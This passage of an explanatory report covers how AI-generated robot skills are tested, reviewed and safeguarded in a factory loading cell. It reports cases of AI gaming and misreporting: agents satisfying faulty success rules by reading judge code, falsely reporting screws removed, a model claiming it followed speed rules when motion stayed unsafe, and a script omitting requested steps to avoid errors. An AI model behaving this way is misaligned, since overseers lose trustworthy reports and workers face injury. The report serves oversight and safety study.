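Hu and colleagues also ran a larger experiment in which a second, independently built simulator stood in for the robot. On barcode scanning, the toolbox almost never worked there before the first adaptation trial, although the agent had developed it through many simulated experiments. Success averaged 85 percent with the full method and 58 percent when the agent made repairs without testing them in the corrected simulator.

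These results support using an imperfect simulator to find repairs, but they don't show that the corrected simulator is accurate in general. The agent itself judges whether a replay matches, and it could reproduce a failure while getting the cause wrong. If a real part slips, for instance, either lowering the friction or weakening the gripper would make it slip in the simulator. The 30 trials after the freeze are stronger evidence because the agent could no longer adjust anything to fit them.

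Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, leave the simulator as it is and correct the estimate of the success rate. Their method, SureSim, runs the policy under the same conditions in simulation and on the robot, measures the average difference, and applies that difference to a much larger set of simulated trials:

estimated real success = success in the extra simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

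Suppose the integrator picks 50 tray layouts at random and runs each one on both the robot and the twin. The robot succeeds on 43, and the twin succeeds on the same 43 plus three more. The correction is (43 − 46)/50, or −6 percentage points. If the twin succeeds on 93 percent of another 1,000 random layouts, the robot's estimated success rate is 87 percent.

The uncertainty is about 7 percentage points either way by a standard approximation, compared with 10 for the 50 physical trials alone. The benefit depends on how closely the twin's results match the robot's. If the two had disagreed on seven of the 50 layouts, six in one direction and one in the other, the simulations would have reduced the uncertainty by almost nothing.

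Badithela and colleagues saved 20 to 25 percent of the physical trials in their own experiments, which is useful, but most trials still have to run on the real robot. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) found that with 30 pairs and 20 extra simulations, SureSim's estimate was less accurate than an ordinary average. According to the paper, SureSim's main strength is its statistically valid error margins. Those margins assume that the tested layouts are a random sample of the ones the robot will meet. If the integrator tests only dry parts, the correction won't account for oily ones.

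### Errors by the judge

Even in a perfect digital twin, a test can give the wrong answer if it scores success incorrectly. Simulation benchmarks usually score success with a rule written in code. According to Li and colleagues, Qiwei Chen and colleagues audited seven such benchmarks in 2026 and found 22 bugs and four design limitations. One rule counted a bottle as in the bin when the robot had knocked it off the table. Some bugs were outside the scoring rules, such as in how the benchmark loaded its instructions. After the auditors' corrections, one policy's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4 to 53.2 percent, moving it from last place to first.

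Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of audit in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*. A language model reads a task's instruction and the code that judges it, then looks for situations where the two would disagree. It builds each situation in the simulator and runs the original judging code on it. A second model, which never sees the code, decides from images of the scene whether the robot has completed the task.

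Across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, the system found 61 defects. In 40 of them the judge accepted an incomplete task, and in 21 it rejected a valid one. In one task, the robot had to put a computer mouse on a stand. The judge reported success while the gripper was still holding the mouse 21 centimetres above the stand, because the rule checked the command to open the gripper and not whether the fingers had opened. A loading-cell judge that relied on the gripper command could make the same mistake.

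Song and colleagues repaired the rules by measuring physical contact, matching the conditions to the instruction and requiring success to last one second. The original and repaired rules gave different results on up to 9.1 percent of a policy's trials. An AI model made the visual decisions in this audit, so some of the 61 cases may be wrong, but people can inspect the images and lines of code for each one.

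A real robot has no access to exact object positions, so developers often use a vision-language model to judge whether a task succeeded. The balanced accuracy of 0.77 mentioned earlier was the best result on *FailBench* (2026), which contains 2,197 recorded attempts, mostly by real robots. The judges did well when success depended on visible movement. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, none exceeded 0.60, which is not far above guessing. A force measurement or a gentle pull would be a better test of whether a clamp is holding a part firmly than a picture, because a firm hold depends on contact.

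Some newer judges score higher in familiar settings. Li and colleagues report that RoboJev reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent when its developer tested it on 268 new recordings from an environment in its training data. They also note that learned judges tend to err by accepting failures, in studies that report the direction of the errors. Text can also influence judges. In one experiment, researchers took videos of a robot losing progress and added a log line with a false report of progress. Correct verdicts became wrong 10 to 35 percentage points more often than with a neutral line. A generated skill that logs "part seated" could mislead its judge in the same way.

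The effect of a judge's errors depends on how good the skill is. The table assumes a judge that labels 77 percent of successes and 77 percent of failures correctly.

| Skill's true success rate | Share of trials the judge accepts | Share of accepted trials that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 23% |
| 5% | 26% | 85% |

The judge underrates the good skill and overrates the bad one. Its approval is least trustworthy early in development, when most attempts fail, and retrying makes this worse. If an agent repeats a load until the judge accepts it, a skill that never works has a 73 percent chance of approval within five attempts, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

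*SEAR* (Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that practise robot tasks, describes a run in which the agent had to build its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 trials. The detector reported success in 699 later trials and was wrong in 91 percent of them (about 636). Each report of success ended the attempt, and the agent saved it as a fact for later use. The run scored 4.6 percent, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent. The researchers could detect the problem because a separate judge, which the agent could not access, produced the final scores.

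### Why training finds the judge's mistakes

An AI system that generates skills usually tries many versions and keeps those with the highest scores. Suppose one loading skill seats the part properly 90 percent of the time, while another always leaves it leaning on the rim of the fixture, where the camera cannot see the gap. If the judge accepts every leaning part, the second skill scores 100 percent and the system keeps it. This can happen even if the system has no information about the blind spot, as long as one of the skills it tries happens to benefit from it.

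Reinforcement learning can do this gradually, because every wrongly rewarded attempt makes similar attempts more likely. In *CriticHack* (2026), Li and colleagues measured the effect in simulation with Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots. They report that training a policy with Robometer's scores as the reward raised task success by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object by 10.9 points. When they used the simulator's own completion signal as the reward, these failures rose by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

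Robometer's average performance hid this weakness. Given a random successful attempt and a random failed one, Robometer scores the successful one higher 81 percent of the time. When the failed attempt involves the wrong object, this falls to 37 percent, which is worse than chance. *CriticHack* recommends testing judges on this kind of plausible failure and monitoring training with a measurement that is independent of the reward. In the loading cell, the camera could supply the reward, and a scale under the fixture could show whether the right part had arrived.

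A judge can also become less reliable as the skill improves, even if the judge isn't used in training. Li and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned a controller using correct results from the simulator. The controller's success rate rose from 66.8 to 97.0 percent. But a vision-language judge accepted as successes 50.0 percent of the failures in which the gripper held the object above its target without placing it, up from 31.1 percent before tuning. A larger share of these failures were in positions that were hard for the judge to distinguish from success. The total number of accepted failures still fell, so tuning was worthwhile, but the judge's original error rate no longer applied.

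Tests can also mislead when an agent can read the code that judges success. Li and colleagues compared an agent that could read the success rules with one that learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. On 16 tasks whose rules did not match their instructions, the first agent's skills scored 51.6 percent under the original rules and the second's scored 27.8 percent. After the researchers corrected the rules, the scores were 45.0 and 47.2 percent. Reading the code had helped the first agent satisfy the faulty rules without making it better at the tasks.

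### One mistake in both the skill and its test

As the misread part height showed, one mistake can enter both a skill and its test. An independent tester makes this much rarer. If the system that writes the skill and the tester each misread 5 percent of drawings, and their errors are unrelated, both will get the same drawing wrong only 0.25 percent of the time. If one model writes both the skill and the test from a single reading, nearly all of its mistakes will appear in both, and the test will catch almost none of them.

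Sun and colleagues found evidence of this in their tool-storage task. The program checked its work after each stage, and the benchmark separately evaluated the whole task. Late in development, 26 of 202 trials failed. Of those, 24 had passed all the program's own checks and would have counted as successes without the benchmark's evaluation. The agent found from the videos that some tools were in the right slots but not lying flat, so it added a check for tilt and a movement that presses down the raised side.

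Some developers assign the test and the robot program to separate AI roles. Li and colleagues describe PyRUA-DataFarm, in which one role writes the success test and freezes it before another writes the program. A third reviews every recorded run. Freezing the test prevents the program's author from adjusting it to make the program pass. The roles may still share a misunderstanding, particularly if they all use the same model and the same ambiguous drawing.

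An independent source of facts gives better protection. In the loading cell, the integrator could measure the heights of several real parts with a caliper, put them in the test and keep the file where the coding agent cannot change it. If the agent had read a height as 40 millimetres instead of 50, its code would then fail in simulation, before the gripper hit a real part.

### Successful but unsafe trials

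A judge may correctly recognise that a part is loaded without checking how the arm got it there. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds safety rules, written in signal temporal logic, to existing simulated tasks. A robot breaks these rules if it makes excessive contact, disturbs nearby objects, destabilises an object it is holding or touches itself. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90 percent of tabletop trials but broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 percent of their trials.

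Fewer than 10 percent of trials failed, so even at the lower end of that range, at least 8 percent of trials were both successful and unsafe. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of the successful trials broke a rule. An ordinary success score would not show any of these violations. The percentages are not injury rates, however, since nudging a nearby cup would count as a violation.

Safer policies need not be less capable. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another simulated benchmark, four policies were unsafe in 12.5 to 37.5 percent of their successful trials, and the better-performing policies tended to have lower percentages. That pattern might come from better general control, so a factory still has to test the skill it plans to use against its own safety rules, in trials that include the relevant hazard, such as a worker reaching for the tray.

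### How many trials are enough?

ReSkill succeeded in 62 of 80 physical trials, which gives an estimated success rate of 77.5 percent. If every trial had the same chance of success and no result affected another, a standard 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 67 to 85 percent. Sun and colleagues' trials covered eight tasks of varying difficulty, so the interval applies only to that mix. For a factory interested in the apple task, the relevant result is 9 successes in 10 trials, with an interval of about 60 to 98 percent.

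Small samples are especially misleading when an AI system offers many candidates. Suppose it produces thirty loading skills, each with a true success rate of 80 percent, and the integrator tries each one ten times. The chance that at least one succeeds all ten times is about 97 percent. Choosing that skill is reasonable, but its ten successes should not count as evidence that it is better than the others. The integrator needs to run new trials of the chosen skill. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their main simulated result, an average success rate of 83.6 percent, includes trials they had used to select the programs.

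Comparing good skills takes many more trials. An integrator would need about 1,500 trials of each skill to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between 95 and 97 percent success. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that most reported improvements on the popular LIBERO benchmark could not be shown to be statistically significant. A small model that could not process language also scored at or near the best published results on LIBERO, so a high score there doesn't establish that a policy can follow instructions.

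A run without failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If the chance of failure is *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.01, so 300 flawless trials rule out failure rates much above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the same limit. The loading cell would complete 300 loads in two and a half hours.

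Safety functions must meet a much stricter limit. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 5 percent gives *T* ≈ 3/λ, or about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night. If a single dangerous failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

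A fleet of a thousand robots could collect those hours in 125 days and would encounter real oil, glare and wear. But their hours can be combined only if the robots run the same version of the skill in similar conditions. A robot behind a fence provides no evidence about how the skill behaves near a worker. If a coding agent changes the skill every week, much of the earlier evidence may no longer apply. Someone also has to notice each dangerous failure, even when nobody is close enough to get hurt. People would be working beside the robots before all the evidence was in, so the factory needs some other reason to believe the robots are safe.

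Ten thousand simulated copies of the cell, running at normal speed, could produce three million hours of trials in about 12 days without endangering anyone. Those trials would bound the failure rate only in the twin, and the twin's accuracy is much less certain. If 50 paired trials showed no disagreement between the twin and the robot, the true rate of disagreement could still be almost 6 percent, and more simulation wouldn't reduce that figure.

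Targeted search uses simulated trials more efficiently by looking for conditions that cause failure. Suppose the arm drops a part only when the part is oily, lies in the last row of the tray and reflects the ceiling light. If each condition occurs in one load in a hundred, independently of the others, all three occur together in an average of one load in a million. Random trials would need about three million loads for a 95 percent chance of including that combination. Testing every combination of the three conditions, each present or absent, takes only eight loads. Software can also use the robustness score from signal temporal logic to search for trials that come closest to breaking a rule.

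To turn such a discovery into a failure rate, the integrator has to know how often the conditions occur in the factory. If the parts are reflective because of oil, the combination occurs once in 10,000 loads, or about every 83 hours in this cell. Badithela and colleagues note a similar difficulty in self-driving research, where engineers have used weighted simulations to estimate safety but struggle to model how often real situations arise.

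If the search finds a dangerous case and engineers reproduce it on the robot in an empty cell, they have enough evidence to reject or repair the skill. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it covers only the conditions it can vary. For example, it can't find a slip caused by oil if the twin has no setting for oil.

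## What do human checkers do, and what do they miss?

The worker who refills the tray could tell the integrator that the parts are oily, because the oil gets on her gloves. People can contribute such knowledge at every stage of approval, but each stage shows them only part of how the skill behaves. For the loading cell, the integrator might divide the work like this:

| Stage | What the person sees | What stays hidden | Who can refuse |
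|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the task and specification | The instruction, the rules and some example runs | Situations that nobody thought to describe | The integrator for the safety rules, the machining engineer for the definition of a good load |
| Reading the code or reward | The steps, limits and numbers | Whether the numbers match the real cell, and what a trained policy has learned | The robot programmer |
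| Watching a simulated run | The arm's path and its collisions with modelled objects | Whatever the twin omits or gets wrong | The programmer, after asking the worker at the tray |
| Supervising the first physical run | The real arm, parts and clamp at low speed | Rare failures and effects that appear only at full speed | The programmer holding the enabling switch |
| Releasing the skill to production | Test reports and the exact version of the skill | Faults that the tests missed or the reports got wrong | A named engineer who did not produce the skill |
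| Watching normal production | Dropped parts, odd movements and near misses | Gradual changes, and anything that happens while nobody is looking | Any worker can stop the arm, but only the responsible engineer can put the skill back into use |

### Approving the task

Reviewers can disagree widely about what is acceptable, so approval can depend heavily on who does the review. *GenSim* (2023) describes a system in which a language model writes simulated tasks for training robots. According to Li and colleagues, three users passed 80, 63 and 41 percent of 30 generated tasks. If all three judged the same 30, the most lenient user passed at least 11 tasks that the strictest one rejected. Three people are too few to show how much reviewers usually differ, and the percentages don't show who was right.

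One reviewer might accept a part that sits a millimetre high in the fixture, while another rejects it. The integrator can reduce such differences by writing down the acceptance criteria before anyone looks at a skill. If both reviewers also check a few of the same skills separately, they will discover disagreements before they affect production.

### Reading the code or the reward

A wrong program can be easy to read. A reviewer could perfectly understand the line of code with the misread part height, but would find the error only by checking the drawing or measuring a part.

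*Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that some generated programs for ABB robots looked plausible as text, but ABB's simulator showed that their error-recovery movements were unsafe. The method still needs an expert to supervise it and a simulated cell prepared in advance.

Code can also run without errors because it skips the difficult part of the job. Li and colleagues describe an early system in which GPT-4 wrote scripts for a laboratory robot that handles liquids, then corrected them using error messages from a simulator. One script avoided errors by omitting the requested operations. A reviewer could catch this by matching each instruction to the line that carries it out.

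Rewards are harder to judge by reading because they specify what earns points, not how the robot will move. In BIRD, a comparison of AI systems that write rewards, nine simulated walking and crawling policies scored more than 75 percent of a reference reward. Li and colleagues report that human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. The reviewer therefore needs to watch the trained policy as well as read its reward.

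A reviewer's opinion of code can also depend on who seems to have written it. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. The code was randomly labelled as written by a junior or senior author, with or without AI. The AI label had no detectable effect, but the engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior author's work.

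Nearly 98 percent of the participants used AI to write code, so a team new to these tools might react differently to the AI label. The effect of seniority could matter in a factory, where reviewers might trust an agent-written skill more than they should because a senior engineer submitted it.

Some participants left no comments even on the buggy code, so Butler and colleagues began requiring at least one comment per review. The experiment measured ratings and comment counts, not the share of bugs people found. If a factory adopts the same requirement, it still won't know from this alone whether anyone found the fault.

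### Watching a simulated run

A simulated run can show problems that are hard to find in code, such as a gripper swinging low over a tray. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that turns a written instruction into a list of robot steps and plays them in a physics simulation before two real arms carry them out. Thirty-five people each planned a kitchen task, such as clearing a table, with three versions of the interface. One hid the steps, one listed the main steps, and one let people inspect and edit every movement.

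Participants said they had more control and understood the system better with the editable version than with the one that hid the steps. They also rated the editable version as more work than the simple list (38 versus 30 on a standard workload scale). But their success at the task did not differ significantly between versions.

All three versions included the simulation, so the study doesn't show how much the simulation helps. Participants simulated their plans seven or eight times on average with the editable version, compared with four or five times when the steps were hidden.

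A person watching a simulation of the robot still has to notice any faults. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) describes software that flags them. The software records the simulated arm's motion and runs five checks, called critics. These look for collisions, excessive speed, excessive use of space, places where the arm could pinch a hand, and "spearing", in which the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point. When a critic raises a warning, the user can press a button to have a language model revise the program.

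Eighteen people, recruited through a university mailing list, wrote programs for three tasks. On a 10-point quality scale, those who used five software critics averaged 6.8 on the first task and 6.7 on the second, compared with 5.6 and 5.4 for those without. On the third and hardest task, the scores were 5.6 with the critics and 3.9 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same critics produced the scores, so the study shows that people fixed more of what the software flagged, but not that a robot safety expert would have found the programs safer.

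One participant admitted pressing the repair button without analysing the problem. Another paid little attention to speed warnings, assuming the robot would work behind a barrier. That assumption would be dangerous in the loading cell, where a worker reaches for the tray every few minutes.

Kim and colleagues also tried putting the safety rules in the language model's instructions instead of checking the motion. The model often wrote that it had followed a rule, for example by reducing speed, when the resulting motion was still unsafe, so a reviewer who relied on its explanations would be misled. Neither approach reliably removed pinch points within five attempts. If a pinch point remains between the gripper and the fixture, the reviewer needs the authority to reject the skill, because another repair attempt may not help.

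### The first physical run

The programmer next tries the skill on the real arm. As in ordinary teaching, the arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while she holds the three-position enabling switch. The low speed gives her time to react. If she takes half a second to notice a wrong movement and release the switch, and the arm then brakes at 3.3 metres per second squared, it travels about 13 centimetres before it stops. At its normal speed of 1.0 metres a second, it would travel about 65 centimetres.

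Physical runs can contradict earlier evidence. Li and colleagues describe a study of robotic endoscopy in which replayed recordings seemed to support one combination of controllers, but all 16 insertion attempts on the physical system ended in an emergency stop. In another study, researchers halted tests of a model that directly controlled a real robot after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

A slow run hides some faults, though. Suppose a slightly oily part has a friction coefficient of 0.2, so that the 15-newton grip can support 6 newtons. The half-kilogram part weighs 4.9 newtons, and lifting it faster requires more force:

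| Run | Upward acceleration | Force needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced speed | 1.0 m/s² | 5.4 N | The part stays in the gripper |
| Full speed | 3.3 m/s² | 6.6 N | The part slips |

The programmer can find this fault by raising the speed in steps, with everyone outside the guarded area. A learned policy needs extra care because slowing the arm also makes the camera images change more slowly, so the policy may behave differently at full speed.

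First runs also bring people close to the robot. To judge whether the gripper clears a part by two millimetres or ten, the programmer may have to stand inside the area that is normally fenced off while the arm moves in ways nobody has seen before. This helps explain why the Swedish and Japanese studies in OSHA's manual found many accidents during programming, testing and repair. Those studies predate generated skills, so they don't show whether AI makes each run more or less dangerous.

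But AI could increase the number of first runs. A factory that introduces one new program a month needs 12 first runs a year. If it approves four generated skills every working day, it needs about 1,000. Even if each run is as safe as before, people will face the danger about 80 times as often.

The integrator can run some of this testing behind closed guards. Li and colleagues cite a system that ran about 850 physical trials in 24 hours with three human interventions. Such a system could repeat a loading skill hundreds of times before anyone stood beside the arm, though someone would still have to enter the cell to intervene.

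### Releasing a skill and stopping it later

The engineer who releases a skill to production works mostly from records, and an agent's own records can be wrong. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent controlled a machine for taking apart electric-vehicle batteries. On the harder task, 11 of its 13 failures in one mode were false reports of success, in which the agent listed screws as removed when they were still in the battery. Before signing, the engineer should look at some loaded parts, or at measurements that the agent could not edit.

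Approval also has to apply to one exact version of the skill. In the *SHRIMP* study, six participants reported that similar instructions had produced different plans. So an engineer who approves the instruction "put the next part in the fixture" has not approved the program the AI system writes from it next time.

A system for physics experiments with trapped ions, also in Li and colleagues' survey, handles this with a digital token tied to the exact contents of a command. The system issues the token only after the script has run within set limits in a simulator or an operator has approved it, and the equipment rejects any command without a token. The loading cell's controller could similarly reject any skill whose checksum differs from that of the approved version.

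Developers can also limit what an agent may do on its own. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an agent for programming factory controllers with four levels of access, called Chat, Code, Compile and Deploy. A factory could let the agent write and compile programs but reserve deployment for an engineer.

The engineer also has to be free to refuse a skill. If refusing means explaining a late delivery to the factory manager, while approving takes one click, the engineer will tend to approve doubtful skills. The factory can make this less likely by requiring a written reason for each approval and letting the engineer refuse without proving that the skill is dangerous.

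After release, nearby workers see the skill run more often than anyone else, but they may overlook warning signs when the robot eventually succeeds. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot failing at a pick-and-place task, then decided whether to stake part of their payment on the robot. They seemed to forgive failures that ended in success. A worker might similarly ignore an arm that drops a part and picks it up on the third try. An automatic count of retries would show the responsible engineer that the skill was getting worse.

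Workers will also give up reporting problems if nobody acts on their reports. If a worker stops the arm because it came too close and a supervisor restarts it a minute later, she has little reason to stop it next time. The engineer should record each stop and decide whether the skill may run again.

### Do people trust AI output too readily?

Automation bias is a tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Several of the nine studies paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no expertise or personal stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work.

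That is mildly reassuring when a programmer checks a robot cell she knows well, but time pressure could make even experts less careful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes its main evidence on this point from pathology, and checking tissue images may have little in common with checking a robot's path.

Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, studied four engineers who program industrial robots at AKE Technologies and who each have at least seven years' experience with ABB's simulation software. The engineers worked on typical tasks, such as extending a program, reversing a path and stacking batteries, on two days eight weeks apart. One engineer missed the second day. They finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with a coding agent, and 14 of 21 without one.

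One of the tasks tested how well they could find faults. The head of the team hid eight errors in a program, two in its syntax and six in its logic. Adding up both days gives these totals for the logic errors:

| Condition | Attempts | Logic errors hidden | Logic errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 4 | 24 | 19 |
| With the agent | 3 | 18 | 5 |

The most experienced engineer, with 14 years' practice, left all six logic errors in place when he or she used the agent.

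Seven attempts are too few to show how large the effect is, and automation bias is only one possible explanation. The engineers delegated everything to the agent, even adding a comma, and in long conversations it moved away from correct solutions. They also said it was a problem that the agent had no access to the simulated cell where engineers normally check a robot's movements. Fares and Herbold ran the agent on an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, because the company's data could not leave its own computers. A stronger model might have found more errors. Still, a factory should not assume that an expert with an agent will find at least as many faults as the expert would alone.

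None of these studies measured how many faults people find in AI-written robot code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on AI-written changes to ordinary software, calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in reviewers. Until someone runs such studies on robot code, an integrator can roughly estimate what share of faults its own reviewers find by hiding known faults in a few skills and counting how many they catch. The integrator must then make sure those skills never reach the robot.

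### More skills than reviewers

Suppose an AI system takes 15 minutes to generate a skill and a person takes two hours to review it. In an eight-hour day, the system produces 32 skills and one reviewer checks four. After five days, 140 skills are waiting for review, which is seven weeks' work for that reviewer. The factory would need eight reviewers to keep up.

If the lone reviewer tries to check all 32 skills in an eight-hour day, each gets 15 minutes. Suppose one skill in ten is faulty, a two-hour review catches 80 percent of the faulty skills, and a 15-minute review catches 30 percent. She would release an average of 2.2 faulty skills a day. If she instead spent two hours on each of four skills and held back the rest, she would release one faulty skill about every 12 working days.

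Hurried reviews may also make people worse at reviewing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) theorizes from programmers' opinions that large amounts of AI-written code make reviews shallower, so reviewers learn less about the code and their later reviews get worse. This is plausible, but the theory isn't based on measured performance.

The factory could review a random sample and release the rest unread. If the reviewer checks 4 of each day's 32 skills, each faulty skill has a seven in eight chance of escaping review. The sample also provides only a little information about the whole batch. If she checks 20 of the week's 160 skills and finds no faults, about 20 of the others could still be faulty at the 95 percent confidence level, even if she never misses a fault. Sampling is therefore a better way to check for faults that waste parts than for faults that could injure someone.

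Sorting skills by risk uses the time better. Of the day's 32 skills, perhaps 24 only change a part's dimensions and need five minutes each, six change the grip and need 20 minutes each, and two change the arm's path near the worker and need the full two hours each, for a total of eight hours. But the misread height of 40 millimetres would count as only a change of dimensions, even though the gripper would still hit the part. To catch that error, the checker would have to compare the number with a measured part during the five-minute review.

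Running automated checks first can reduce the reviewer's work. If software rejects half of the 32 skills for breaking speed limits, colliding or failing in simulation, and settles enough questions about the other 16 to cut each review to 30 minutes, one reviewer can finish them in a day. Someone has to build and maintain the checks, and false alarms would use up some of the time saved. The reviewer also has to know what the checks don't cover, or she may assume that a skill that passed can handle oily parts.

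The saving is more doubtful when the automated check is a review written by a language model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert software developers received such reviews. They found more minor problems, but they didn't find additional serious ones or save time. A fixed rule about speed is more useful for saving time, because the reviewer doesn't have to check it once the software has checked every line.

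If these measures still leave too much work, the factory can hold back skills until someone has reviewed them. This gives up some of the speed that made generated skills attractive, but it prevents injuries from unreviewed skills.

### What vendors publish about human approval

General Robotics' announcement of GRID's automated development loop does not mention a person approving a skill. The company's chief executive, Ashish Kapoor, told GeekWire that the system can "magnify and accelerate each engineer's capability". This suggests that engineers are still involved, but the article doesn't say what they check or whether they can refuse a skill. The company may well have an approval procedure that neither text describes.

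General Robotics advertises that a new skill can be created and deployed in as little as two days, which would leave enough time for a careful two-hour review. But that review would not fit into the hour and a half it advertises for transferring a skill to a different type of robot. A transferred skill needs a new review because the new arm may have a different reach, a longer stopping distance and different places where it can trap a hand.

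Several automation vendors also include conversational coding assistants in their programming software. According to *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, these products lack controlled evaluation datasets, so customers have little basis for judging how much review the generated code needs. Before buying any such system, a factory should ask who approves each skill, what that person examines, how many skills they approve in a day and how many they have rejected.

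## What limits the harm when a faulty skill gets through?

Some faulty skills will get past the proofs, tests and reviewers, so the loading cell needs protection that works even when the skill is wrong. In the usual design, the skill only proposes movements, and a separate, simpler system passes each one on, reduces it or stops the arm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues for such a system because no check before deployment can guarantee that a robot with learned components will meet only situations its developers anticipated.

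### Limits on movement, force and space

The laser scanner and monitored standstill already respond to the worker's position, whatever the skill commands. The integrator can also limit the arm's speed, force and workspace, and run those limits in the robot's safety controller, where the coding agent can't edit them.

Each limit has to allow for the arm's response time. Suppose the arm approaches a wall behind the fixture at 1.0 metres a second. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 15 centimetres to brake, the controller has to act 25 centimetres before the wall. At half the speed, about 9 centimetres would be enough.

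How well a force limit protects people also depends on the arm's speed. If the controller detects contact within 0.02 seconds, an arm moving at 1.0 metres a second would travel another 17 centimetres before stopping, which could crush a hand against the fixture. At 0.1 metres a second, it would travel 3.5 millimetres. The integrator therefore has to combine the force limit with a low speed limit near the fixture.

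Such limits don't rely on the AI system's judgment. Li and colleagues describe a test of DroneServer, which lets a language model fly a drone only through checked commands. In 110 simulated trials designed to make a drone cross a geofence, the model declined 48 commands and the server blocked the other 62, so no drone left the permitted area.

Besides slowing production, stopping whenever somebody comes near makes jobs such as passing tools to a person almost impossible, Quartz reports.

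### Switching to a trusted controller

Sometimes the protective system must do more than brake. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor tracks the robot's state while the unverified controller runs. If the robot approaches an unsafe state, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. The backup in the loading cell might brake the arm, raise it clear of the fixture and park it.

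The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Engineers therefore calculate a safe region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup can bring the robot to its target without breaking a limit. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a cautious estimate of this region makes the monitor interrupt good skills too. Their system for mobile robots recalculates the region as conditions change and chooses among several backups. It maintained safety when the researchers injected faults, and it also shielded a controller trained by imitation.

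In the traditional design, the backup keeps control once it takes over, so one false alarm would halt the loading cell until somebody reset it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the neural controller take over again and retrains it to make fewer unsafe choices.

The backup should also work differently from the skill. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a component offers little protection against design faults, which are common in learned components. If the skill and the backup both use the same vision model to find the fixture, one reflection can cause both to locate it incorrectly. A backup that uses only the arm's joint sensors and a stored parking position would avoid that.

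The backup may not need to be proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that proof. In a case study on groups of F-16 aircraft, their method prevented collisions even though the neural-network controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

### Slowing the arm as it gets closer

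Simplex replaces the skill's commands all at once, while a safety filter changes them gradually. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains the difference. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula for how far the robot is from breaking a limit. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory, with applications including a robot walking across stepping stones.

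Suppose the arm must stay at least 0.5 metres from the worker, and *d* is the distance between them in metres. The barrier function is *h* = *d* − 0.5, which is positive while the arm is far enough away. The filter lets *h* shrink no faster than α*h*, where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. Since *h* shrinks at the speed at which the arm and the worker approach each other, the rule becomes:

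closing speed ≤ α(*d* − 0.5)

With α = 2 per second, the limit is 1.0 metres a second at a distance of 1.0 metre, 0.2 metres a second at 0.6 metres, and zero at 0.5 metres. If the arm starts 1.0 metre away and always moves at the limit, its margin of 50 centimetres shrinks to about 7 centimetres after one second and about 1 centimetre after two, but never reaches zero. The filter sends the arm the permitted command closest to the one the skill proposed, so it can slow the arm's movement towards the worker without changing its sideways movement.

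The guarantee depends on accurate sensing. If the scanner overestimates the distance by 10 centimetres, the arm can come within 40 centimetres of the worker. The measurement also has to be recent and cover the nearest points of both the worker and the arm, including anything the gripper is holding.

The arm also has to brake hard enough to follow the limit. If the worker stands still, this requires a deceleration of α times the closing speed, or 2.0 metres per second squared at 1.0 metres a second. The example arm can manage 3.3. With α = 5, the arm could keep moving at 1.0 metres a second until it was 0.7 metres away, but it would then need to brake at 5.0, which is more than it can manage.

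A moving worker is harder to protect because the closing speed includes her own speed. If she walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second, the arm has to retreat at 0.6 metres a second when she is 1.0 metre away, and at 1.4 metres a second when she is 0.6 metres away. Its limit is 1.0 metre a second, so at the shorter distance the filter has no safe command left. This is why the protective distance of 1.04 metres calculated earlier includes her walking speed.

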